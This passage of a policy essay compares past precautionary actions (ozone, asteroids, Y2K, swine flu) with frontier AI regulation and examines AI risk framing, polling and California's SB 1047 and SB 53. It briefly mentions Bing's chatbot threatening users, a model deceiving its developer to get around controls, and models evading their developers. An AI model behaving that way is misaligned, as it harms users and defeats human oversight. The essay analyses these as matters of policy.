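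The American ban on CFC aerosols rested on theory alone, which shows that a government can act before any damage is visible when the sacrifice is small. Governments restricted the more valuable uses of CFCs only after scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer. This partly supports the view that governments need a signal before they act, but the signal in this case was a measurement, made before anyone could point to mass injury.

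### Asteroids

Astronomers estimate that an asteroid more than a kilometre across, large enough to ruin harvests around the world, hits the earth about once every 500,000 years. If such an impact killed a quarter of humanity, a person who lives for 75 years would have about a 1 in 27,000 chance of dying in one. In 1994 the astronomers Clark Chapman and David Morrison estimated an American's chance of dying in an impact at about 1 in 20,000, similar to the chance of dying in a plane crash.

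Congress took an interest in the risk of a large asteroid impact, although none has happened in recorded history. In March 1989 an asteroid a few hundred metres wide passed within 700,000 kilometres of the earth, and astronomers noticed it only afterwards. Congress asked NASA to study the problem. In July 1994 pieces of a comet struck Jupiter and left dark marks as large as the earth, and a House committee asked NASA for a plan to find the large asteroids. In 1998 NASA set itself the goal of finding 90% of them within ten years.

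NASA reached its goal a little late, by 2011, when it had found about 900 of an estimated 980 near-earth asteroids wider than one kilometer. None of those found is on course to hit the earth in the next century. The search removed most of the uncertainty about large impacts for about $4 million a year of public money. With six billion people alive, such impacts would kill an average of about 3,000 people a year, although in almost every year they kill no one.

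Governments were less willing to pay for the search for smaller asteroids. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of asteroids wider than 140 metres by the end of 2020, but astronomers had found only about 40% by then. In February 2013 a small asteroid exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, and injured about 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass. After that, NASA's budget for the search doubled, reaching $40 million by 2014.

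The search for asteroids is a good example of a government acting on a calculated probability, but it was an easy case. It was cheap and restricted nobody, so no industry had a reason to oppose it. Even then, a near miss and a spectacular impact on another planet helped to start the search.

### The year-2000 bug

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes an early example from 1992, when a 104-year-old American woman was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because her birth year was recorded as "88". By the late 1990s people feared that power, water and banking would fail at midnight on December 31, 1999.

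The United States spent about $100 billion preparing for the Year 2000 computer problem, including $8.5 billion by the federal government, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Worldwide estimates range from $300 billion to $500 billion. Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000.

Thomas, who led Deloitte's international services for the year 2000 problem, believes the repairs are the main reason it caused little disruption. When engineers moved a Swedish nuclear plant's clocks forward, its computers shut down the reactor. The British army's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired without repairs. Some errors were missed and did harm. A program used in nine British hospitals miscalculated women's ages, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome.

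The economist John Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, thinks most of the money spent on the Y2K bug was wasted. He points out that Italy's national committee on the bug first met in February 1999, yet the country had no serious trouble, and neither did the many schools and small businesses that had done nothing. Consultants had forecast that 35% of failures would come during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. No critical system was reported to have failed in 1999, so Quiggin argues that people should have expected no critical failures in 2000 either. He would have repaired the few systems that could not be allowed to stop and fixed the rest as they broke.

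Quiggin's case has some weak points. Italy's spending was not negligible. It spent about $2.5 billion in 1999 alone, half as much as the United States relative to its number of telephone lines, a rough measure of how computerised a country was. Italy also benefited from other countries' work, since suppliers had corrected their products and automated tools had cut the cost of repairs from a dollar or more per line of code to a few cents. Organisations were repairing systems throughout 1999, so the fact that there were few failures that year does not show what would have happened without repairs. The small businesses are harder to account for, though many probably relied on standard software that its makers had fixed.

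The Senate committee judged the spending justified, but one of its findings supports Quiggin's argument. Forecasters had expected 2% to 3% of the chips built into machinery to fail. Tests in late 1999 put the figure at 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. Many of the most frightening predictions depended on those chips failing, and repairs can't explain such a large error in the forecast.

Most likely, repairs prevented many real failures in business and government software, and the danger to machinery was mostly imaginary. Nobody knows how much of the money was wasted. Quiggin found no serious evaluation afterwards, and Slate's *Was Y2K a waste* criticizes the Senate report for avoiding the question. Neither Thomas nor Quiggin is neutral, since Thomas sold the repairs and Quiggin had predicted in 1999 that the bug might never cause harm.

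A manager in 1998 had almost the opposite incentives to the mayor considering a levee, who will probably leave office before the flood. The manager knew the exact date of any failure and expected to be blamed for it. Quiggin notes that a manager who did too little might also be sued, whereas nobody was likely to be punished for spending too much. Most organisations were also protecting their own systems, so they kept much of the benefit. IT Brew's *Why nothing happened during Y2K* (2025) also counts the clear deadline as an advantage.

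Nobody got lasting credit for meeting the Y2K deadline. The historian Zachary Loeb says in KSJD's *Y2K looking back on the bug that wasn't* (2024) that when people do what a crisis requires, others often remember the crisis as a joke. Governments also did not act especially early. Programmers had discussed the problem since the 1980s, but according to Quiggin, politicians took it up only in the late 1990s, when it was too late for a cheap and complete solution.

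### How often is precaution a mistake?

Critics of precaution often say that it leads governments to regulate dangers that don't exist. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013), a chapter for the European Environment Agency, examines 88 alleged examples. It counts a case as a false alarm only if regulators suspected a risk and imposed measures against it, and later evidence showed with "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the risk was not there.

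Only four cases qualified. The others can be counted from the list at the end of the chapter:

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

One of the 28 real risks is damage to the ozone layer, which a 1994 book had dismissed.

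People sympathetic to precaution judged the cases, but critics of regulation supplied most of the list, so the choice of cases if anything favoured the critics. The judgments are more open to question. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) argued that the original version of the study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), classified risks as "real" on weak grounds, such as a claimed statistical association that might not be causal, or a regulator's deliberately pessimistic assumption. Such criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real. Hansen and Tickner concede that some judgments are subjective and say they published their classification so that others could check it.

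Even if every verdict is right, there would be 36 false alarms instead of four if all 32 unsettled cases turned out to be harmless and regulated. The definition also leaves out rules that cost far too much to reduce a real but minor risk, which is much of what critics such as Sunstein complain about. A list of alleged false alarms can't show how common false alarms are among all precautionary rules. The study is good evidence that critics' favourite examples are often wrong, but it doesn't support Hansen and Tickner's broader conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between".

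One of the four cases they accepted led to deaths. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of swine flu, and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, which had killed at least 40 million people. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, saying that "you ought to gamble on the side of caution".

About 40 million Americans had been vaccinated by December, when officials suspended the programme after receiving 107 reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The syndrome was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among others. The epidemic never came, and the programme cost governments more than $124 million. The lawsuits that followed probably cost another $100 million.

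The decision to prepare was still reasonable given what people knew in March 1976. The 1968 flu pandemic had killed 33,000 people in the United States and cost the country $3.9 billion. On the financial cost alone, Ford's $135 million plan was worth the money if it had at least a 3.5% chance of preventing a repeat. The choice to vaccinate everyone immediately is harder to defend. One adviser had proposed making the vaccine and storing it until the flu reappeared. Officials feared that distribution would then take too long, but they kept to their plan even after small studies of volunteers and monkeys suggested that the virus was mild.

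### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

Five conditions seem to have made early action easier. None of the four cases met all of them:

| Condition | Recombinant DNA | Ozone | Asteroids | Year-2000 bug | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Measurable hazard** | Not at first; experiments followed | Yes, from 1985 | Yes | Partly, by moving clocks forward | Disputed: tests measure some abilities, not the chance of catastrophe |
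| **Cheap substitute** | Partly: safer bacteria and laboratories | Yes for sprays; affordable for most other uses | Not needed | Yes, but costly in total | Disputed: narrower systems could do some of the work |
| **Few actors** | Yes | Yes, fewer than six major producers | Yes | No | Yes at the frontier; disputed for how long |
| **Expert agreement** | On a pause, mostly; on the danger, no | Partial in 1987, strong by 1988 | Yes | On the bug, yes; on its severity, no | No |
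| **Deadline** | No | No | No | Yes | No |

Governments can fail to act even when these conditions are met. In 1946 the United States proposed putting all atomic energy under international control. The hazard was beyond doubt and only one country had the bomb, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own weapon three years later. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) cites this failure as a warning that it is hard to bind countries to an agreement even when they know the risks.

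It also describes a later case in which voluntary restraint failed. By 2018 scientists broadly agreed that nobody should yet alter the genes of human embryos to produce babies, but a Chinese researcher did it anyway, and China made it a crime only afterwards. The 1974 pause held at a time when few laboratories could do the experiments. An agreement among today's leading AI developers might hold for similar reasons, but it would weaken as more companies learned to build comparable models.

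The most important difference between AI and CFCs is that CFCs had substitutes. A refrigerator works about as well with another coolant, so DuPont could profit from the ban. A company that wants a system able to do almost any office job has no safer product to buy instead, and no developer would obviously profit from a halt. That could change if a developer found a reliably safer way to build such systems, because it would then have the same reason as DuPont to want its rivals' methods banned.

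Some policies can work without most of these conditions. Testing AI models for dangerous abilities, like searching for asteroids, requires no substitute, deadline or agreement on the odds of disaster. Unlike the asteroid search, however, it depends on the cooperation of companies that may not like the results.

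## How AI risk is framed, and how the public responds

Companies would find it harder to refuse tests they dislike if voters demanded those tests. Voters' demands depend partly on framing, meaning which features of a problem people stress when they describe it.

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, was one of them. In March 2025, Google itself complained to the US government that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI, in a passage that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes. These two ways of describing AI, and three others in common use, lead to different demands:

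| Frame | Example | What it asks government to do | Whom it recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human extinction** | The statement of May 2023 | Limit or halt the most powerful systems, ideally worldwide | AI researchers and people already worried about AI |
| **Public safety** | California's SB 53, September 2025 | Require safety plans, tests and incident reports | Voters in both parties |
| **National security** | Britain renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, February 2025 | Test models for help with weapons and hacking; control exports | Defence officials and security-minded conservatives |
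| **Children and workers** | A bill by two US senators to ban AI companions for minors, October 2025 | Restrict chatbots; help people who lose jobs | Parents and unions |
| **Innovation and national leadership** | Google's complaint, March 2025 | Pass few rules, and the same ones everywhere | Developers, investors and officials worried about China |

The same danger can be framed in several ways. If an AI model might help somebody make a pathogen, a campaigner can call that a step towards extinction, a threat to public health or a weapon. The choice affects who takes charge. If defence officials do, they may keep their test results secret, which keeps dangerous instructions from spreading but also prevents the public from checking whether the developer fixed the problem. They may also conclude that their country must build the most powerful model first, so the national security frame can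 support an AI race as easily as regulation.

The public-safety frame is closest to the economic argument that firms do too little to protect strangers from harm. Opponents often respond to this frame by alleging regulatory capture.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of the extinction frame say it draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and false information. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim between February and June 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were British and the rest American.

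One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read five about AI's present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in tone. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

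The extinction headlines led participants to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings for present harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. Participants consistently thought present harms were more likely than catastrophic ones.

In the second study, however, the extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The larger third study, with 4,800 participants, found no such effect.

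The experiments are good evidence of what people worry about just after reading the news. But a person can easily worry about two things at once, while a committee with time for one AI bill a year has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open whether talk of extinction diverts funding, expertise or regulators' attention. Answering that would require studying budgets and legislative agendas instead of survey answers.

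### Which messages people prefer

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, compared 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time and asked which were the most and least compelling, repeating this 15 times. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Extinction came last overall, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

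Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate how fast exponential growth becomes large, and engage less with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. The 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war, seems to count against this explanation because it did affect public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people in 1983 remembered bombed cities, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

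The ranking is limited evidence because the method measures only how messages compare with one another. If the extinction messages persuaded 40% of people to support AI rules and all the others persuaded 45%, extinction would rank last but still be worth using. With only three messages per theme, one weak message can also lower a theme's score considerably. Mental health scored badly largely because of a single line about AI as a therapist. Several of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, although that gives them no obvious reason to prefer one theme to another.

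Other studies have found different messages that work:

- In a preregistered American experiment from 2025, the economist Abel Brodeur and co-authors found that negative messages about AI's environmental effects increased support for regulation. It made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them.
- *UK Compass*, a survey of 2,774 British adults, tested five policy messages. Only one, about reining in the power of technology billionaires, appealed to supporters of both the left-wing Greens and the right-wing Reform UK. A former teacher in Lancashire said of AI, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us."
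- *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries to choose between imaginary sets of rules. They preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation, and government authority to private authority.

Longer arguments may also work where headlines and slogans don't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on a Harvard event in March 2026 about a book on AI and extinction. Among the 89 people who answered surveys before and after the event, the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. People who choose to attend such an event are hardly typical, and the study had no control group. Still, the theory about avoiding death predicts that people will recoil from the subject,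 and the newcomers did not.

### From opinion to action

Almost all of this evidence comes from what people tell researchers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) gives a reason not to rely on that to predict what they will do. In its experiments, people talked with an AI model that tried to persuade them to support a real petition, on subjects such as democratic reform and nuclear disarmament. In the first study, the conversations increased signing by 12.8 percentage points. They also improved people's opinions of the petitions, but the versions that changed opinions most were no better than the others at getting signatures. A frame that does well in a message test could likewise fail to get people to write to their legislators.

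In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the British research group Social Change Lab calls the distance between concern and participation a "mobilization gap". Its randomised trial of March 2026 measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different harms. On the trial's index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, though that total alone cannot show which harm prompted them to sign.

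Extinction ranked at the bottom in both this trial and the American test, but their results on jobs differed. Trippenbach and colleagues describe focus groups that may explain the difference. Participants cared a great deal about losing work to AI but rarely saw it as a political matter, and many thought retraining was their own responsibility.

The public has acted most clearly so far against data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities of midterm voters opposed building them in their community, and that voters rejected them in nearly every ballot measure. Those votes hurt the industry, but people may have been voting about water and electricity bills, with no view on whether AI is safe.

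### Wide support, low priority

Several polls in 2026 found large majorities in favour of AI rules. Weingarten (2026) reported on a University of Pennsylvania poll in *Most Americans say government regulates AI 'too little,' survey shows*, and Balara (2026) reported on a Fox News poll in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute had voters choose between policies. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) presented a poll in which the magazine The Argument also asked voters how much AI matters to them compared with other issues.

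| Poll | Date in 2026 | Sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Pennsylvania | Reported May 26 | Americans nationally | How much has government done to regulate AI? | Nearly two-thirds: "too little" |
| Fox News | Published May 28 | Registered voters | How urgent is it for the federal government to address AI regulation? | Extremely 40%, very 37% |
| The Argument | May 29 to June 3 | 3,008 registered voters | Is AI likely to cause human extinction? | Likely 27% |
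| The Argument | May 29 to June 3 | 3,008 registered voters | What are your top two issues? | AI 6% |
| AI Policy Institute | June 10 to 11 | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation? | Standards 78%, none 8% |

The AI Policy Institute campaigns for AI safety rules, and its 78% result is partly due to the alternative respondents were offered, which left all responsibility with the people who use AI. Its other results show how much wording matters. Support for banning a local data centre was 57% when the alternative was to allow one with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% when the alternative included mandatory safeguards.

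Support for federal oversight was at least 59% in each of eight differently worded questions. It was lowest for national-security testing of the most capable models, so the national security frame may be less popular with voters than it is in Washington, although the questions described different policies and so don't provide a clean comparison of frames. Republicans were more supportive of the security measures than Democrats, with 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supporting export controls. Only 16% of voters wanted Congress to bar states from regulating AI.

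The innovation frame does poorly when pollsters test it directly. Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of almost 6,200 Americans by a conservative research group, asked about Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation. Among voters nationally, 32% agreed and 31% disagreed. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) asked 1,741 registered voters in February to weigh rules against America's lead in AI, and they consistently chose rules. Gallup found in 2025 that Americans wanted both safety rules and national progress in AI. The leadership frame works for politicians only if voters believe that the country can't have both.

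Voters give AI a much lower priority than these majorities suggest. In The Argument's poll, 25% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not put it among their top two issues. Only about 2% both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two. So about 7% of the people who expected extinction made AI a priority, compared with about 5% of everyone else, a difference that could be due to rounding. Persuading more voters that AI could end humanity might therefore do little to change how they vote.

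Voters may care about AI even if they don't rank it as a top issue. A voter who can't afford groceries, for example, may worry about AI but have more pressing concerns. On election day in November, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (2026). All other issues shared the remaining three in ten, roughly.

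Legislators can ignore a large majority when few voters would change their vote over the issue. Suppose a district has 100,000 voters, of whom 70% support an AI safety law and 20% oppose it, but only 2% of each side would change their vote over it. A legislator who backs the law gains 1,400 votes and loses 400. If an industry-funded advertising campaign on some other subject then takes away 1,500 votes, supporting the law leaves the legislator 500 votes worse off. If 6% of each side would change their vote, the law brings a net gain of 3,000 votes, more than the campaign takes away.

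Voters' priorities can change suddenly. Jain compares AI with abortion, where polls did not reveal how much the issue would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with Jain, worried that only a crisis would shift voters' priorities on AI in the same way. On a smaller scale, Trippenbach and colleagues report that hardly anyone searched online for "AI regulation" until August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots.

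### Should campaigners talk about extinction?

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, thinks superintelligence gets far too much attention. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set out its position in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They take long-term risks seriously, but they object to ranking problems in a way that lets even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by all future generations, outweigh any injustice to people alive today. They argue that people who rank problems this way can never treat present harms as equally important, and so can't really cooperate with those who focus on present harms.

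They also think the extinction frame suits AI companies. In their view, the companies' profits are safe if AI remains controllable, and profits no longer matter if it doesn't. The companies can also look responsible by funding safety research, while nobody asks them about discrimination or working conditions. *Nature* took a similar view in a 2023 editorial, calling stories about existential risk "fearmongering" and asking for serious discussion of actual risks. *Big bang, low bar* responds to that editorial.

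The argument about ranking is strong against people who count the interests of trillions of future people, but weaker against those who fear a catastrophe within twenty years, because such a catastrophe would violate the rights of people now alive. The argument about money is incomplete. Loi and colleagues report that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research, but this diverted money from accountability work only if the foundation would otherwise have funded that work. Their claim about companies' interests is also hard to reconcile with the tens of millions of dollars that parts of the industry have spent against laws on catastrophic risk.

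*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes the distraction argument step by step. In one version, talk of extinction creates hype, which attracts investment and so makes present harms worse. The paper's simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the fast progress then made more people worry about extinction.

Others deny that the two causes compete. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues this in general terms, and *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) proposes ways present harms could make a catastrophe more likely. Loi and colleagues themselves describe one such way. Human rights violations could weaken democracies, which might then fail to cooperate against a larger threat.

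Both sides also need some of the same institutions. Inspectors with access to a company's models could check both for racial bias and for whether the models help people make weapons, and a law that protects whistleblowers covers people who report either problem. Both sides therefore have reason to support creating a regulator, but they would compete over its priorities. A test for bias in hiring doesn't show whether a model can evade its developer, and a regulator with twenty staff would have to decide which test to run first.

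### The cost of leading with popular concerns

Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to talk about jobs, children and relationships instead of extinction. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends building up to catastrophe. In July and August 2026, the firm had conservative and liberal focus groups turn dials to show their reactions to messages about AI. The most persuasive story began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved on to the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and only then to catastrophe. These were focus groups, not a randomised experiment, but they suggest that campaigners may be able to discuss extinction if they don't begin with it.

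The climate movement provides a precedent. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits it with making a global problem tangible by linking it to immediate harms such as traffic pollution. That link was unusually direct, because a car's exhaust pollutes the street and warms the planet, so a single rule against burning petrol reduces both. AI's present harms often have different causes from the catastrophes people fear, and a campaign may win a remedy that does little about the larger danger:

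| Concern | Likely remedy | Effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| A local data centre | The town refuses permission | Slight, because the developer builds elsewhere, unless most places refuse |
| Children and chatbots | Age checks and limits on AI companions | Slight, unless the law also creates a regulator with wider powers |
| Lost jobs | Retraining, income support or limits on automation | Slight, unless the limits also slow the development of new models |
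| AI agents that break into computers | Security rules, tests before release and incident reports | Direct |

Waging Nonviolence (2025) makes a similar complaint about campaigns such as those that led American cities to ban facial recognition. The campaigns addressed "specific harms rather than the larger systemic risks" and never combined into a wider movement.

A popular campaign can still be the better choice if its law also reduces catastrophic risk slightly. Suppose an extinction campaign has a 5% chance of winning a law that cuts the risk by 20%, and a children's campaign has a 40% chance of winning its own law. The extinction campaign reduces the risk by an expected 1%. The children's campaign matches that only if its law would cut the risk by at least 2.5%. A law that creates a regulator able to inspect AI companies could do this, but one that only requires companies to check users'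 ages could not.

Regulators sometimes acquire wider duties. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 owed much to the father of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who died in 2017 after seeing material about self-harm on social media. The act covers fraud and terrorism as well as harm to children, but all of these involve what people see online. Extending such a law to how companies train frontier models would be a much bigger step, and the parents who campaigned for the original law might see no reason to support it.

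### Obama and Trump in September 2026

At an event with House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries in early September 2026, Barack Obama urged Democrats to make AI a campaign issue (Fortune, *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue*, 2026). He said he would tell voters, "Here's our plan for safety", and explain how to keep children from being "corrupted" by AI. He would also talk about job losses "in very concrete ways", including where they would fall.

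On September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. When a reporter in Ireland asked President Trump about this the next day, he said that "we can put guardrails" but gave no details. He blamed unnamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen", and said that "whoever wins with AI wins". Trump was not responding to Obama, but each had described the issue in a way that suited his party.

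Trump's reply works only against predictions. A politician can't tell people that a higher electricity bill or a redundancy "won't happen" once it has, which is one advantage of Obama's emphasis on concrete effects. But laws on frontier AI are mainly meant to prevent harm that has not happened yet. Democrats who talk only about electricity bills and jobs avoid Trump's objection by leaving out the main reason for those laws. Obama put safety first on his list but described it least. Two days after Trump spoke, Sargent (2026) argued in *The Real Reason Obama's Harsh Warning to Dems About AI* that most Democrats had roughly the right position but made their case far too narrowly to convey what was at stake.

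A voter who accepts Trump's view of AI risk has no reason to want protection from a catastrophe, however popular safety rules are in general. Campaigners can choose when to bring up catastrophic risk, but if they want laws against it, they will eventually have to argue about the evidence.

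## How much evidence an AI law should wait for

Legislators who accept that AI might cause a catastrophe still have to decide how much evidence to require before they pass a law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma". AI models improve from month to month, while evidence about their dangers arrives slowly and major laws take years to pass. A government that acts on weak evidence may impose useless or harmful rules that it then finds hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

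More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which makes no policy recommendations but explains why the evidence is slow to arrive. Tests before a model's release often fail to predict what it will do afterwards. In one study, models that researchers had trained to sound warmer were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests. Developers also know things that outsiders don't, including what went wrong while they were building a model.

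Governments may have better tests if they wait, but waiting won't reveal what companies prefer to keep private. The companies that could tell governments the most are also the ones a law would restrict.

### Should evidence come before rules?

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a loose coalition of politicians, investors and academics who want AI rules to meet a high standard of evidence. One member, Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should not write new rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. If a chatbot repeats instructions that anyone can find in a library, its marginal risk is small. That year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that risks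 should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

Early laws sometimes misjudge a technology. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it.

Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard of evidence favours inaction, because the available evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. Researchers also tend to study the harms easiest to measure. A clean record can mislead them about rare failures. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine missions before it exploded in 1986. A shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of exploding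 on each flight would complete nine flights 39% of the time.

They also compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco industry's long campaign against regulation, and complain that five of the *Path* article's authors did not disclose their ties to companies that AI rules might affect. The five should have disclosed those ties, but their failure to do so doesn't make their argument wrong. The tobacco comparison also relies on a case in which the danger was real. More evidence would have helped in 1976, when the United States vaccinated 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came.

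Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules, such as a ban on releasing certain models, limit what developers may do with AI. Process rules govern how developers do it, for example by requiring them to register their models, record their tests and report accidents. A lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the process rule will produce some of the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, including outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers.

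Some opponents fear that the information will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if policymakers found the information persuasive, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. That is a good answer, but the two kinds of rule are hard to separate. A law that requires an outside assessment before release regulates only the process, but it also delays the release until the assessment is finished.

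The two sides now largely agree about process rules. The *Path* article had already called for incident reporting, though it gave regulators no particular role. In 2025 Bommasani and many of the same researchers wrote in *Science* that policy should itself speed up the production of evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarises where AI researchers around the world agree, also calls for governments to set up "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure". The harder question is whether a law should be able to stop a developer from releasing a model.

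### California's two attempts

In August 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that could have done so. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), their developers would have had to:

- build the means to shut a model down before they began training it
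- publish and follow a safety protocol
- take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure
- withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents within 72 hours

A new Board of Frontier Models would have approved the detailed regulations.

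Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting, but said that a California law "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He objected that the bill regulated large models even when people used them for basic tasks, and ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous. He preferred the bills he had recently signed on "specific, known risks".

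Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", according to Gizmodo's *California Governor Vetoes AI Bill Aimed at Preventing Catastrophic Harms*.

Newsom's position is consistent if enough evidence can build up before a catastrophe, but the bill's audits and incident reports would have supplied some of that evidence. His objection was strongest against the ban on release, because developers and courts had little help from the available tests in telling a reasonable risk from an unreasonable one. The objection was weak against incident reporting, but California's governor can't veto part of a policy bill, so he couldn't block the ban and keep the reporting.

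Newsom then convened a group of experts led in part by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a co-author of the *Path* article. The group's June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections as near-term priorities, according to the Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The group thus endorsed several of the measures that Casper and colleagues wanted, even though Li had called for high standards of evidence. Wiener rewrote his next bill, SB 53, to incorporate the findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

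SB 53 kept the published safety plan, the incident reports and the whistleblower protections. It dropped the ban on release, the general duty of reasonable care, the shutdown requirement, the compulsory audits and the board. It also added a requirement that large developers regularly send the state summaries of any catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

The reporting duty is much narrower in SB 53 than in SB 1047. Under SB 1047, the theft of a model's weights was an incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, according to the text in AGORA, it is an incident only if somebody dies or is injured as a result. Late amendments limited some categories to incidents that cause harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls. This counts as an incident even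 if no harm results, provided it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

California's law does not require a developer to report the theft of a model that has not yet hurt anybody. This is a serious weakness in a law meant to produce evidence, because regulators can learn a great deal from near misses, as they do in aviation.

### New York and the European Union

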